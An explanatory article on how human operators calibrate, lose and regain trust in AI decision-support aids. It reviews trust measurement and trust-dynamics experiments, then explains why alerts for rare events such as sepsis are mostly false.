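# How human operators lose trust in AI decision support, and how it is recalibrated

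## What trust in an AI aid means and how it is measured

AI decision support is software (the aid) that watches a situation and warns or advises the person who does or supervises the work (the operator). Aids flag hospital patients who may be getting worse, warn air traffic controllers of aircraft on converging paths, warn ships' crews of possible collisions, and pick out suspicious network activity for security teams. Even an accurate aid does little good if the operator ignores it, and believing a poor one can do harm. Since the 1980s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have treated trust as one of the main things that decide whether operators act on an aid's advice.

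A nurse on a night shift might be caring for eight patients while software monitors their vital signs and laboratory results. The software sends an alert to her phone when it estimates that one of them is likely to deteriorate in the next few hours, but she cannot see how it reached that estimate. She can go to the bedside at once, open the chart first, or finish what she is doing. If she goes and the patient is fine, another patient has waited ten minutes, but if she stays and the alert was correct, the patient it flagged may end up in intensive care.

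### Trust, trustworthiness and dependence

The most common definition of trust in this field comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. For example, a nurse using software that flags failing patients wants to reach them in time. She is uncertain because she cannot verify every estimate, and vulnerable because her patients suffer if the software is wrong. She would hardly need to trust the software if she could quickly check each alert, or if its errors had no consequences.

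Other researchers had defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the act of putting oneself in someone's hands. Lee and See defined it as an attitude, based on a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. A nurse may believe that an aid is accurate, trust it, and intend to answer its alert, but not go because she is resuscitating another patient. An observer who counted her absence as distrust would be mistaking the effect of workload for an attitude. It is therefore useful to have a separate word, dependence, for acting on the aid's output, whatever the operator thinks of the aid. Trust influences dependence, but the two can differ widely.

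Trustworthiness, unlike trust, is a property of the aid. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) separates a system's actual trustworthiness from the trustworthiness that a user perceives. The nurse has only her perception to judge by, so if a software update makes the alerts better or worse, her trust will stay the same until she has seen some of the new alerts or heard about them from a colleague.

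Lee and See sort the information that feeds trust into three kinds. Performance is what the aid does, such as how often its alerts have been right on this ward. Process is how it works, such as giving a lot of weight to breathing rate. Purpose is why its designers made it and whether the operator is using it for that job. Software meant for adults on general wards is outside its purpose with a child. People also infer one kind from another, such as process from performance or performance from purpose. Lee and See argue that trust with only one of these bases is fragile. A nurse who knows only that recent alerts were right has no other reason to trust the software after a wrong one, whereas a colleague who knows about the breathing rate can see why it reacted to a patient who had just climbed the stairs. The argument is plausible, but much of the evidence Lee and See apply to machines comes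 from studies of trust between people, including couples and managers.

### Calibrated trust, misuse and disuse

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the aid can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the aid's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They add that trust should have resolution, meaning that a large change in capability produces a large change in trust, and specificity, meaning that it attaches to particular functions and moments. Suppose an aid detects sepsis well but internal bleeding poorly, and is unreliable for new patients with only one set of readings. A nurse with moderate trust in all its alerts would be about right on average, but would trust the bleeding alerts and the alerts for new patients too much and the other sepsis alerts too little.

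Researchers describe the behaviour that follows from bad calibration with two terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is relying on automation more than its performance warrants, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

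*The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) treats the absence of both misuse and disuse as the outward sign of calibrated trust. This sign is useful but fallible. For example, a nurse whose hospital requires her to respond to every alert will do so regardless of how much she trusts the system.

By this definition, a fall in trust can be an improvement, because an operator who loses trust in a bad aid sees it more accurately. Researchers have paid little attention to distrust, and Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that only 6% of papers on human-AI interaction measure it.

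### Hits, misses and false alarms

According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers balance false alarms against missed events without considering how frequently the event occurs. An aid that either alerts or does not can produce four outcomes. The table shows these with invented figures for 200 patient-shifts (one patient over one shift), in 20 of which the patient deteriorates.

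| | Patient deteriorates (20) | Patient stays stable (180) |
|---|---|---|
| Aid alerts | 16 hits | 18 false alarms |
| Aid is silent | 4 misses | 162 correct rejections |

Sensitivity is the share of real events that the aid detects, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-events for which it does not alert, here 162 of 180, or 90%. Most such software calculates a risk score and alerts when the score passes a threshold. If the hospital lowers the threshold, the aid detects more of the 20 patients who deteriorate but also gives more false alarms among the 180 who do not. Raising the threshold has the reverse effect. Only a better model or better data can improve both figures at once.

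By checking patients after alerts, the nurse learns what share of the alerts are true, though she does not see the aid's sensitivity or specificity. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV), here 16 of 34 alerts, or 47%. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of silences during which there is no event, here 162 of 166, or about 98%. PPV also depends on how common the event is, and for rare events it can be very low even when the aid is accurate. A vendor can therefore correctly quote 90% specificity to a ward where more than half the alerts are false.

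### Asking operators

Trust is an attitude, so the obvious way to measure it is to ask people about it. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, had people supervise a simulated industrial process and rate their trust in its automation. Their model divided trust into six components: predictability, dependability, faith, competence, responsibility and reliability. The ratings depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. The study is a classic, but its results may not be reliable. FORRT's atlas entry on the study, part of a public record of replications, lists one attempt, which Lee and colleagues made in 2021 with a simulated pasteurising plant. The entry marks the attempt as failed because the data patterns did not match the originals.

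*Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) introduced the questionnaire that most researchers now use. The team objected that earlier questionnaires were based on theory, and built theirs from people's judgments of words. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English judged which of 138 words had to do with trust, and added more of their own. Another 120 students rated how closely each of the 96 words that were kept related to trust or distrust. Thirty more compared 30 of those words for similarity, each judging all 435 possible pairs. The team then used cluster analysis, which groups items by similarity, to derive 12 statements, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system". People score each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely).

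Participants in these studies rated words and did not use a machine. Jian and colleagues proposed a further test of whether people's ratings of a system and their use of it would fall together as its performance degraded. In *Trust in Automation* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database's catalogue of questionnaires for human-robot interaction, expert reviewers note that the 1998 team never explained how it got from words to statements. The reviewers also could not establish whether anyone had tested the statements themselves. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the questionnaire skews answers towards the positive end. A mildly favourable score may partly reflect this bias, so it is safer to compare two aids on the same questionnaire than to read one score as an absolute level of trust.

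Researchers also disagree about whether the 12 answers measure one quantity or two. Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single dimension, because words that scored high for trust scored low for distrust, with a correlation of about −0.95. Scharowski and colleagues tested this with 1,485 people, who each watched two videos of AI systems, one behaving well and the other badly. The systems were a self-driving car and a chatbot, and the bad chatbot made claims such as that 50 is bigger than 5,000. A model with one underlying quantity fitted people's answers poorly. A model with two fitted better, though one of the three main measures of fit was 0.103, above the team's cut-off of 0.06. They advise researchers to report separate scores for trust and distrust.

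The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Jian and colleagues correlated the meanings of words and Scharowski and colleagues correlated people's reactions. A nurse can feel a good deal of both trust and distrust towards the same software even if the two words are opposites in meaning. The 2025 study also confirms that trust scores on the questionnaire differ between a good system and a terrible one. Average trust in the chatbot was 4.57 when it answered correctly and 2.00 when it did not. This does not show whether the scores would also differ between an aid that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 80% of the time, which is the more practical question for a hospital.

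Asking people about automation in general can also mislead researchers about how carefully they monitor a particular system. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, while the others caught 18.7%. Using high scores to identify careless operators would therefore have singled out the group that caught more failures.

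Questionnaires also miss how trust changes over time, as Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*. To track these changes, experimenters ask one short question after every trial, such as how much the person trusts the aid right now. The answers show how trust changed during the session, which a questionnaire at the end would reduce to a single number. However, this method is less precise because a lone question offers no check on whether people understood it as the researcher meant it, and Scharowski and colleagues advise against single questions in general.

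### Watching operators

The alternative is to watch what operators do, but researchers use the word "reliance" in two senses. In Lee and See, and in most papers on AI advice, it means acting on the aid's output in any way. Research on alarms often divides this behaviour into compliance, which is acting as if there is an event when the aid signals one, and a narrower reliance, which is acting as if there is no event while the aid is silent. A nurse who hurries to every alert is complying, and a nurse who skips her own rounds because her phone has not buzzed is relying. One can fall while the other stays the same, so "less reliance" in a paper may refer to either.

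Li and colleagues list the usual behavioural measures of trust: how often people agree or comply with the aid, how long they take to decide, how closely they oversee it and how much they delegate to it. People who trust an aid tend to respond faster and check less, but these behaviours can also have other causes. A nurse who checks the chart before acting may doubt the software, or she may simply be careful. Scharowski and colleagues go further and argue that studies which record only behaviour do not measure trust at all. Physiological signals have the same problem. Skin conductance tends to drop as trust rises, but it also changes with mental load and arousal, both of which are often high on a ward at night. However, researchers can record these signals continuously without interrupting the work.

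Behaviour better shows whether an operator depends on the aid at the right times. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews the measures researchers use for this. The review started from 729 search results and kept 22 studies with objective measures. In 20 of them, people decide alone, see the AI's advice, then decide again, which allows the comparisons below. The names of the measures use "reliance" in the broad sense.

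| Measure | What researchers count | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Decisions that match the advice | Whether the advice was right |
| Switch fraction | First decisions that people change after seeing the advice | Whether the change was for the better |
| Decision accuracy | Final decisions that are right | Whether the aid had any part in it |
| Over-reliance | Cases in which people follow wrong advice | Whether they already held the same wrong view |
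| Relative AI reliance | Switches to the right answer when the first decision was wrong and the advice right | How people treat wrong advice |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first decisions that people keep against wrong advice | How people treat right advice |

Suppose an aid is right in 90 of 100 cases and an operator accepts all of its advice. Her agreement is 100%, her accuracy is 90%, and her relative AI reliance is perfect. The problem shows up in the two measures that cover wrong advice. Her over-reliance is as high as it can be, because she followed the aid in all 10 cases it got wrong. Her relative self-reliance is zero, because she accepted the aid's answer every time she was right and it was wrong. Trust ratings can also miss the problem. Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust and confidence ratings do not necessarily reveal whether people depend on an aid appropriately, since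 someone can report high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to a hospital ward. Twenty of the 22 studies used laypeople or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Most looked at single interactions, although an operator's dependence may change with repeated use. Nearly all the tasks had a fixed right answer and advice that people could accept or reject, which is closer to an alert than to a language model's free text. The two-step procedure also suits advice better than alerts. An alert usually reaches the nurse before she has formed any view of the patient, so she has no first decision to keep or abandon.

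### Four ways an aid can lose trust

False alarms are alerts for events that are not happening, such as a deterioration alert for a stable patient. Information overload is more output than the operator can examine in the time available, even if every item is true and useful. Irrelevant outputs include nuisance alerts, which are technically correct but require no action from the person who receives them, such as a low-oxygen alert sent to a nurse who already knows the patient has chronic lung disease. Weak adaptivity means the aid does not adjust to context, the operator's corrections or changes in the world, so it repeats the same alert about the same patient the next night.

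## How trust changes with each success and failure

An operator's trust shifts a little after each alert, whether the alert proves right or sends her to a stable patient. In 1992, Lee and Moray measured such changes using a simulated pasteurisation plant, in an experiment that *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes in detail. Participants ran two pumps and a heater, and could control each by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. Over three days they completed 10 training trials and 50 further trials, rating their trust on a 10-point scale after each one. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell steeply after each fault.

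Lee and Moray then built a statistical model that predicts trust on one trial from trust on the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a pump has just failed. Because trust depends partly on its previous value, it tends to change gradually. Using a simulated pasteurisation plant, Lee (1992) found in the thesis *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* that a fault affected trust over several trials, so trust did not recover as soon as the equipment worked again. Lee and Moray's experiment had only two faults in 50 trials, so it could not show how people react when failures are routine.

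### Forty decisions with an imperfect aid

Yang and colleagues designed an experiment with many more failures. Seventy-five people each looked at 150 pictures for two seconds per picture, then spent four minutes writing down what they knew about four famous people, which made the later memory test harder. In each of the test's 40 trials, they saw one old picture and one new one and picked the one they remembered. An aid then recommended the left or right picture, they chose again, and the screen showed whether their final choice was right. With only two pictures, they could also work out whether the aid had been right. They then rated their trust in the aid by marking a line from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely", which the researchers converted to a score from 0 to 100.

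The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew it was imperfect but not how often it was wrong. The table shows the average change in trust after each combination of events.

| First choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
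| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

People almost never abandoned a choice that the aid had just confirmed, so the researchers left out the two combinations in which they did. When the aid disagreed with them, 72 of the 75 people kept a wrong choice despite correct advice at least once, and 63 gave up a correct choice for wrong advice at least once.

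Right advice raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points, and wrong advice lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0. Yang and colleagues isolated the effect of the advice by comparing trials that differed only in whether the aid was right. When people were wrong both before and after the advice, trust fell by 4.2 points if the aid was wrong and rose by 1.6 if it was right. When people were right both times, trust fell by 3.7 and rose by 1.2, respectively. Both differences were far too large to be due to chance. The first result from the pasteurisation plant therefore holds even for an aid that fails in 12 trials out of 40.

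These changes did not differ significantly in size between the three groups, but trust after the last trial did, averaging 56.6 for the 70% aid, 73.8 for the 80% aid and 81.6 for the 90% aid. Yang and colleagues conclude that a less reliable aid earns less trust because it fails more often, and that each failure lowers trust by about the same amount regardless of the aid's reliability.

### Trust as a running count

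Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turn this pattern into a simple model. They represent a person's trust at any moment by a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over the values between 0 and 1. Two positive numbers, *a* and *b*, determine its shape. Roughly, *a* is a running count of good experiences with the aid and *b* a running count of bad ones. The predicted level of trust is the mean of the distribution:

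trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Each success adds a weight *s* to *a*, and each failure adds a weight *f* to *b*. The starting values represent what the person believed before using the aid. Suppose a nurse begins with *a* = 9 and *b* = 1, so her trust is 0.90, and both weights are 1. If the first alert is correct, her trust rises to 10/11, or 0.909; if it is false, her trust falls to 9/11, or 0.818.

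The counts also make trust harder to move as experience accumulates. If the nurse had started with *a* = 90 and *b* = 10, her trust would still have been 0.90, but a correct alert would have raised it only to 0.901 and a false one would have lowered it only to 0.891. A bad week with new software can therefore do more harm than the same week a year later. Over a very long run with an aid whose reliability is *r*, trust settles at

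*rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

If successes and failures have equal weights, trust settles at the aid's reliability, *r*. If failures weigh more, trust settles too low. Guo and Yang illustrate their model with weights of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure. With those weights, trust would settle at 0.78 for a 90% reliable aid and at 0.48 for a 70% reliable one.

To test the model, Guo and Yang used trust ratings from 39 people who had each supervised four simulated drones for 100 trials. The operator steered the drones, which looked for threats and sent an alert when they detected one. Guo and Yang predicted each person's trust from the other 38 people's data, the person's own first ten ratings and one further rating every ten trials. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for a more recent model. However, Guo and Yang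 had removed some inputs from the other two models to make the comparison possible, which may have made them less accurate.

The model did not fit everyone. Guo and Yang sorted the participants into three types. "Bayesian decision makers" behaved much as the model predicts. "Oscillators" reported trust that swung widely from trial to trial. Four "disbelievers" reported very low trust almost throughout, however the drones performed. An average curve can hide disbelievers, whose trust would change little if a hospital improved its software.

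The model is also hard to apply to a ward because it assumes that the operator learns at once whether the aid was right. A deterioration alert concerns the next few hours. If the nurse gives fluids and the patient stays well, she may not know whether she prevented a crisis or answered a false alarm. If she did prevent a crisis but counts the alert as false, she will trust the software less even though it was right.

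### Why an unbiased learner also loses more than it gains

Failures can affect trust more than successes even when a person gives both the same importance. In the example above, both weights were 1, but a failure would have lowered the nurse's trust by 0.082, and a success would have raised it by only 0.009. Yang and her colleagues call the greater effect of failures a "negativity bias", which suggests that people are treating the aid unfairly, but the asymmetry alone does not establish that.

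A person who already expects success learns little from another one. When successes and failures each have a weight of 1, a success raises trust by *b* / ((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *b* + 1)), and a failure lowers it by *a* / ((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *b* + 1)). The loss divided by the gain is *a*/*b*, or *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the current level of trust. This ratio is the odds the person gives that the aid will be right next time. The table shows this calculation for four starting levels of trust, all with *a* + *b* = 10.

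| Trust before | After a success | After a failure | Loss divided by gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.545 | 0.455 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.727 | 0.636 | 2.3 |
| 0.90 | 0.909 | 0.818 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 0.991 | 0.900 | 99 |

An unbiased learner therefore loses more trust after a failure than it gains after a success whenever its trust is above one half. By our calculation, Yang's participants lost 2.6 times as much trust after a failure as they gained after a success when they were wrong before and after the advice (4.2 against 1.6), and 3.1 times as much when they were right both times (3.7 against 1.2). An unbiased learner whose trust matched the aid's reliability would have a ratio of 2.3 for the 70% aid, 4 for the 80% aid and 9 for the 90% aid. The observed ratios, which pool all three groups, are near the bottom of that range, so if anything, people overreacted to failures less than the label suggests.

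This comparison is limited because a mark on a trust scale is not a probability. Someone may mark "I trust it completely" while far from certain that the aid will be right. An unbiased learner should also show a much larger ratio with the 90% aid than with the 70% aid, but Yang and colleagues found that reliability had no significant effect on the changes in trust. However, people with the 90% aid saw only about four failures each, so the experiment may have been too small to detect the difference.

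A more basic problem with using the ratio of average loss to average gain to measure bias is that gains and losses must cancel out once trust has stopped drifting up or down. If an aid is right nine times out of ten, its operator has nine gains for each loss, so her average loss must be nine times her average gain, however heavily she weighs failures. Bias would appear instead in the level at which trust settles, and two operators could show the same ratio even if one had settled at a trust of 0.9 and the other at 0.5.

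The level at which trust settles gives some evidence that failures count more than successes. Final trust in Yang's experiment was 6 to 13 points below the aid's reliability in all three groups. If those scores were probabilities and trust had settled by the fortieth trial, failures would have counted about 1.4 to 2.0 times as much as successes. When Guo and Yang fitted their model to the drone operators, they also found that failures generally had more weight than successes. Neither result is decisive, because people who avoid the top of a rating scale would produce the same pattern.

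### Twenty correct diagnoses against one failure

Stronger evidence that failures carry extra weight comes from an experiment in which they were rarer. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an aid named the fault and offered to repair it. Students could check its diagnosis against readings such as tank levels and gas flows. Two groups of 22 students worked through 20 faults that the aid diagnosed correctly, followed by one that it got wrong. For one of the groups, the aid had also got the first fault wrong.

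In the group without the early failure, trust rose over the first three of the four half-hour blocks. After the single wrong diagnosis at the end, it dropped slightly below its level before the session. After 20 successes and one failure, an unbiased learner would end with less trust than it started with only if its initial trust was above 20/21, or about 95%. In the other group, trust fell sharply after the early failure, and the researchers estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to offset it. In the running-count model with equal weights, someone who starts at 90% trust needs nine successes to offset a failure, and someone who starts at 95% needs 19.

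The students may have started out that confident, since their trust was already high after training, but ratings on the 10-point scale can't be converted exactly. They may also have had good reason to react strongly. In the running-count model, the aid's ability is constant, but real equipment breaks, and a first failure after a long run of successes could mean that something has changed. A person who suspects this should lower her trust by more than the count implies, and it was reasonable to suspect it of a pasteurisation pump that had just stopped responding properly.

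A second failure at the end of the session lowered trust less than the first did. This is consistent with unbiased learning, because by then the learner has more experience and less trust to lose.

The fall in trust after the early failure also made students better at catching the aid's mistakes. Those who had seen the failure later checked 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92.0% in the group that had not. They kept this up even as their trust recovered. Across the whole experiment, which included two more groups with shorter sessions, 9 of 44 students accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end when it was the first they had seen, compared with 2 of 44 who had seen one before.

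### The outcome bias and the contrast effect

Suppose the software wrongly rates two patients as stable. One nurse checks on her patient anyway and catches the problem, while another relies on the software and her patient ends up in intensive care. The software made the same error in both cases, so both nurses have the same evidence about its accuracy. If the second nurse loses more trust, she is showing outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its result when that result depended partly on something else.

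Yang and colleagues found this bias after wrong advice. When people had first chosen the right picture, their trust in the aid fell by 5.0 points if they followed its wrong advice and ended up wrong, but by only 3.7 if they stuck to their choice. The difference was fairly small but unlikely to be due to chance. Operators, then, partly forgive errors they catch. A careful team that keeps correcting an aid's mistakes could therefore trust the aid more than it deserves until a mistake goes uncorrected.

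This effect is the closest in the experiment to a plain mistake in learning, but higher trust beforehand might also explain it. Participants chose whether to follow the wrong advice, and they may have followed it when they trusted the aid most. The running-count model predicts that trust falls further when it starts higher. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to control the final outcome themselves.

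Good outcomes had no matching effect. When people had first chosen wrongly, right advice raised trust by 1.9 points if they took it and 1.6 if they ignored it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that people protect their self-esteem by giving the aid too little credit for correcting their mistakes. This is possible, but they did not test it, and right advice raised trust most when it had corrected someone's mistake.

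The contrast effect is a shift in judgement caused by comparison with something else, as when an interviewer rates a job candidate higher after seeing two weak ones. Here the comparison is with the operator's own answer. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when the operator had been wrong and by 1.2 when the operator had already been right. Wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points when the operator had been right and by 4.2 when the operator had also been wrong, though the difference between these two drops fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

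The contrast effect, which Yang and colleagues count as irrational, is less clearly so than the outcome bias. A picture that the person got wrong was probably hard, and the aid's success on a hard picture is better evidence of skill than success on an easy one. Likewise, an error by the aid is more worrying on a picture the person found easy. Participants did not know how the aid worked, so they had some reason to treat its successes and failures this way. The inference would be mistaken only if difficulty for the person were unrelated to difficulty for the aid.

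### Expecting the aid to be perfect

How a first failure affects people's trust depends largely on what they believed beforehand. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports a study in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of the terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, with the help of an automated detector. They initially considered the detector trustworthy and reliable, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable versions of it.

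Researchers often explain such reactions by an expectation that machines, unlike people, should not make mistakes. The bottom row of the table above shows that this expectation can cause a sharp drop in trust even when the learning itself is unbiased. Someone whose trust starts at 0.99 loses 99 times as much trust from a failure as she gains from a success. Her starting trust was too high, and the drop corrects it. However, an unbiased learner's trust would stop falling at about the aid's true reliability. The students who came to distrust reliable detectors let their trust fall below that level.

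Dzindolet and colleagues found that explaining why the detector might err prevented the collapse in trust. Students who received the explanation trusted the detector more and relied on it more. A person who expects a certain kind of mistake has less reason to lose trust when it happens. But the explanation raised trust even when that trust was unwarranted.

### Errors on easy items

Operators lose more trust in an aid when it fails at something they find easy. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson showed this in 2006 with a target-detection task. Some participants had an aid that erred only on difficult trials, while others had one that erred on easy trials. Those who saw easy errors trusted the aid less, disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they most needed help, and performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects in this study, although they can affect behaviour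 differently in other settings.

A nurse might receive a deterioration alert for a patient who is sitting up and eating breakfast. She would reasonably question the next alert, which concerns a quiet patient whose laboratory results have been drifting for hours. Her doubt would usually be justified if the warnings came from a junior colleague, since people who misjudge obvious cases tend to misjudge subtle ones too. But a loose sensor can trigger an absurd alert from software that is still very good at spotting slow trends in blood tests. The nurse can see at a glance that the first alert is wrong but has no quick way to confirm that the second is right, so the software's most visible errors may be poor evidence of its reliability in the cases where it is most useful.

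Unless someone reports the true answer, an operator notices the aid's mistakes mainly on items where she already knows better, and she doesn't notice her own mistakes on hard items, including those the aid would have prevented. Even if she weighed what she saw perfectly fairly, this skewed sample would leave her with too low an opinion of the aid relative to herself.

### Preferring one's own judgement

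Some people refuse an aid's help even when they know that it outperforms them. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, a term they use especially for the loss of confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) reports an early example. Students judged whether 200 photographs contained camouflaged soldiers, viewing each for about three-quarters of a second, and saw an automated detector's answer only after giving their own. They then chose whether to be paid for their own decisions or the detector's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials. Among students who had learned that the detector was far more accurate than they were, 81% chose to be paid for their own decisions.

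The students' choice cost them money, though at most five dollars was at stake. In one of the experiments, 23% of participants justified their choice by saying they did not trust the detector as much as themselves. Other motives may also have played a part, such as wanting to be paid for one's own work. The result shows disuse of a superior aid more clearly than it shows aversion in the strict sense, which means punishing a machine's errors more than a person's. Testing for that requires showing people the same errors from both, and these students only compared a detector with themselves.

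In a related experiment, students saw the detector's verdict before they answered, which produced the opposite problem. They answered wrongly 27% of the time when the detector was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right, so they were now more likely to err by following it than by ignoring it. Dzindolet and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to use a machine's answer instead of looking carefully. One experiment measured a series of quick judgements and the other a single decision about payment, so the order of events may not explain the whole reversal. Still, a nurse who gets an alert before seeing the patient is more like the students who followed the detector too readily than those who refused its help.

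## Why most alerts for rare events are false

The participants in Yang and colleagues' memory test lost trust in aids that were right at least 70% of the time. Hospital alerts are often right much less than half the time, largely because most monitored patients do not have the condition the software looks for. A small error rate among these patients can produce more false alerts than there are true cases.

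### From sensitivity and specificity to PPV

Suppose software screens 10,000 patients for a condition that 1% of them have, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It detects 90 of the 100 patients with the condition. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, or 495 patients. A nurse who answered all 585 alerts would find the condition 90 times, which is a PPV of 15%. If *p* is the prevalence, meaning the share of cases in which the event occurs, the general formula is:

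PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

The table applies it to the same software at three prevalences, again with 10,000 patients.

| Prevalence | True alerts | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

Dividing the true alerts by the false ones makes the cause easier to see:

true alerts / false alerts = (*p* / (1 − *p*)) × (sensitivity / (1 − specificity))

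The first factor is the odds of the event, which are 1 to 99 at a prevalence of 1%. The second factor describes the software and equals 18 here. For half of the alerts to be true, the second factor would have to be 99, which requires a specificity of 99.1% if sensitivity stays at 90%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the required specificity rises to 99.91%. Better sensitivity hardly helps. Software that found all 100 patients with the event but still flagged 5% of the others would have a PPV of only 17%.

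An alert with a PPV of 15% can still be useful, because it raises the patient's chance of having the condition from 1% to 15%, which may well justify checking on the patient. But the nurse sees more than five false alerts for each true one. If she counts each false alert as a failure and gives failures and successes the same weight, Guo and Yang's running-count model predicts that her trust will settle at about 0.15. That level of trust is right for judging whether the patient has the condition, but too low for deciding whether to check.

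### Repeated scores and several detectors

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail. Patients who get antibiotics and fluids early are more likely to survive. Perhaps the most widely used sepsis model comes from Epic Systems, a US company that makes electronic health records. The model scores every patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day.

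Each score is another chance of a false alarm. If each of a day's 96 scores had a 1% chance of causing one, and the errors were independent, a patient without sepsis would have a 62% chance of at least one false alarm per day (1 − 0.99⁹⁶). Real errors are not independent, because two scores 15 minutes apart use mostly the same readings. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the University of Michigan's hospital, about 4% of the scores that should have stayed below the alert threshold were above it, and the median patient received 93 scores. If the errors had been independent, about 98% of patients with that many scores would have been flagged at least once, but the model flagged only 17% of the patients without sepsis. The false alarms were therefore concentrated in a minority of patients,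 who triggered them repeatedly.

Running several detectors together also adds false alarms. If a ward has five detectors, each with a specificity of 95%, and their errors are independent, a patient with none of the five conditions has a 23% chance of setting off at least one. If one odd reading can set off three detectors at once, false alarms affect fewer patients but still average one for every four such patients.

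A hospital could instead require two detectors for the same condition to agree before either alerts. In the example with 10,000 patients and a prevalence of 1%, two independent detectors would together find 81 of the 100 cases and raise about 25 false alarms, for a PPV of 77%. However, two detectors that read the same vital signs tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

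### Why designers set low thresholds

Raising the threshold would remove many false alarms. Designers often keep it low because a missed case of sepsis can kill someone, while a false alarm may cost a nurse ten minutes. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise, gives a formula for this trade-off. It measures the evidence by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the patient's readings are if the event is coming than if it is not. The aid should alert when this ratio exceeds

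*β* = ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (*C*<sub>FA</sub> / *C*<sub>M</sub>)

where *C*<sub>FA</sub> is the cost of a false alarm and *C*<sub>M</sub> is the cost of a miss, each compared with the right response. The first factor is the prior odds against the event, so rarer events call for stronger evidence. The second lowers the threshold when misses are expensive. At a prevalence of 1%, with a miss 20 times as costly as a false alarm, *β* is 99/20, or about 5.

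In terms of probability, the same rule is to alert whenever the chance of the event is above *C*<sub>FA</sub> / (*C*<sub>FA</sub> + *C*<sub>M</sub>), which in this example is 1/21, or about 5%. A designer who follows it accepts up to 20 extra false alarms to catch one more case. Most of a system's alerts can therefore be false because of a deliberate and reasonable choice.

In practice, people often choose thresholds without stating how they weigh missed cases against false alarms. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham network, 2.9% of which involved sepsis. They set one threshold using Youden's index, a common method that maximizes the sum of sensitivity and specificity. That threshold, a score of 9, detected 82%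 of the sepsis cases but flagged 21% of all visits, with a positive predictive value (PPV) of 11%. A higher threshold detected 60% of the cases with a PPV of 20%. No threshold raised the PPV above 50%, even at scores that few patients reached.

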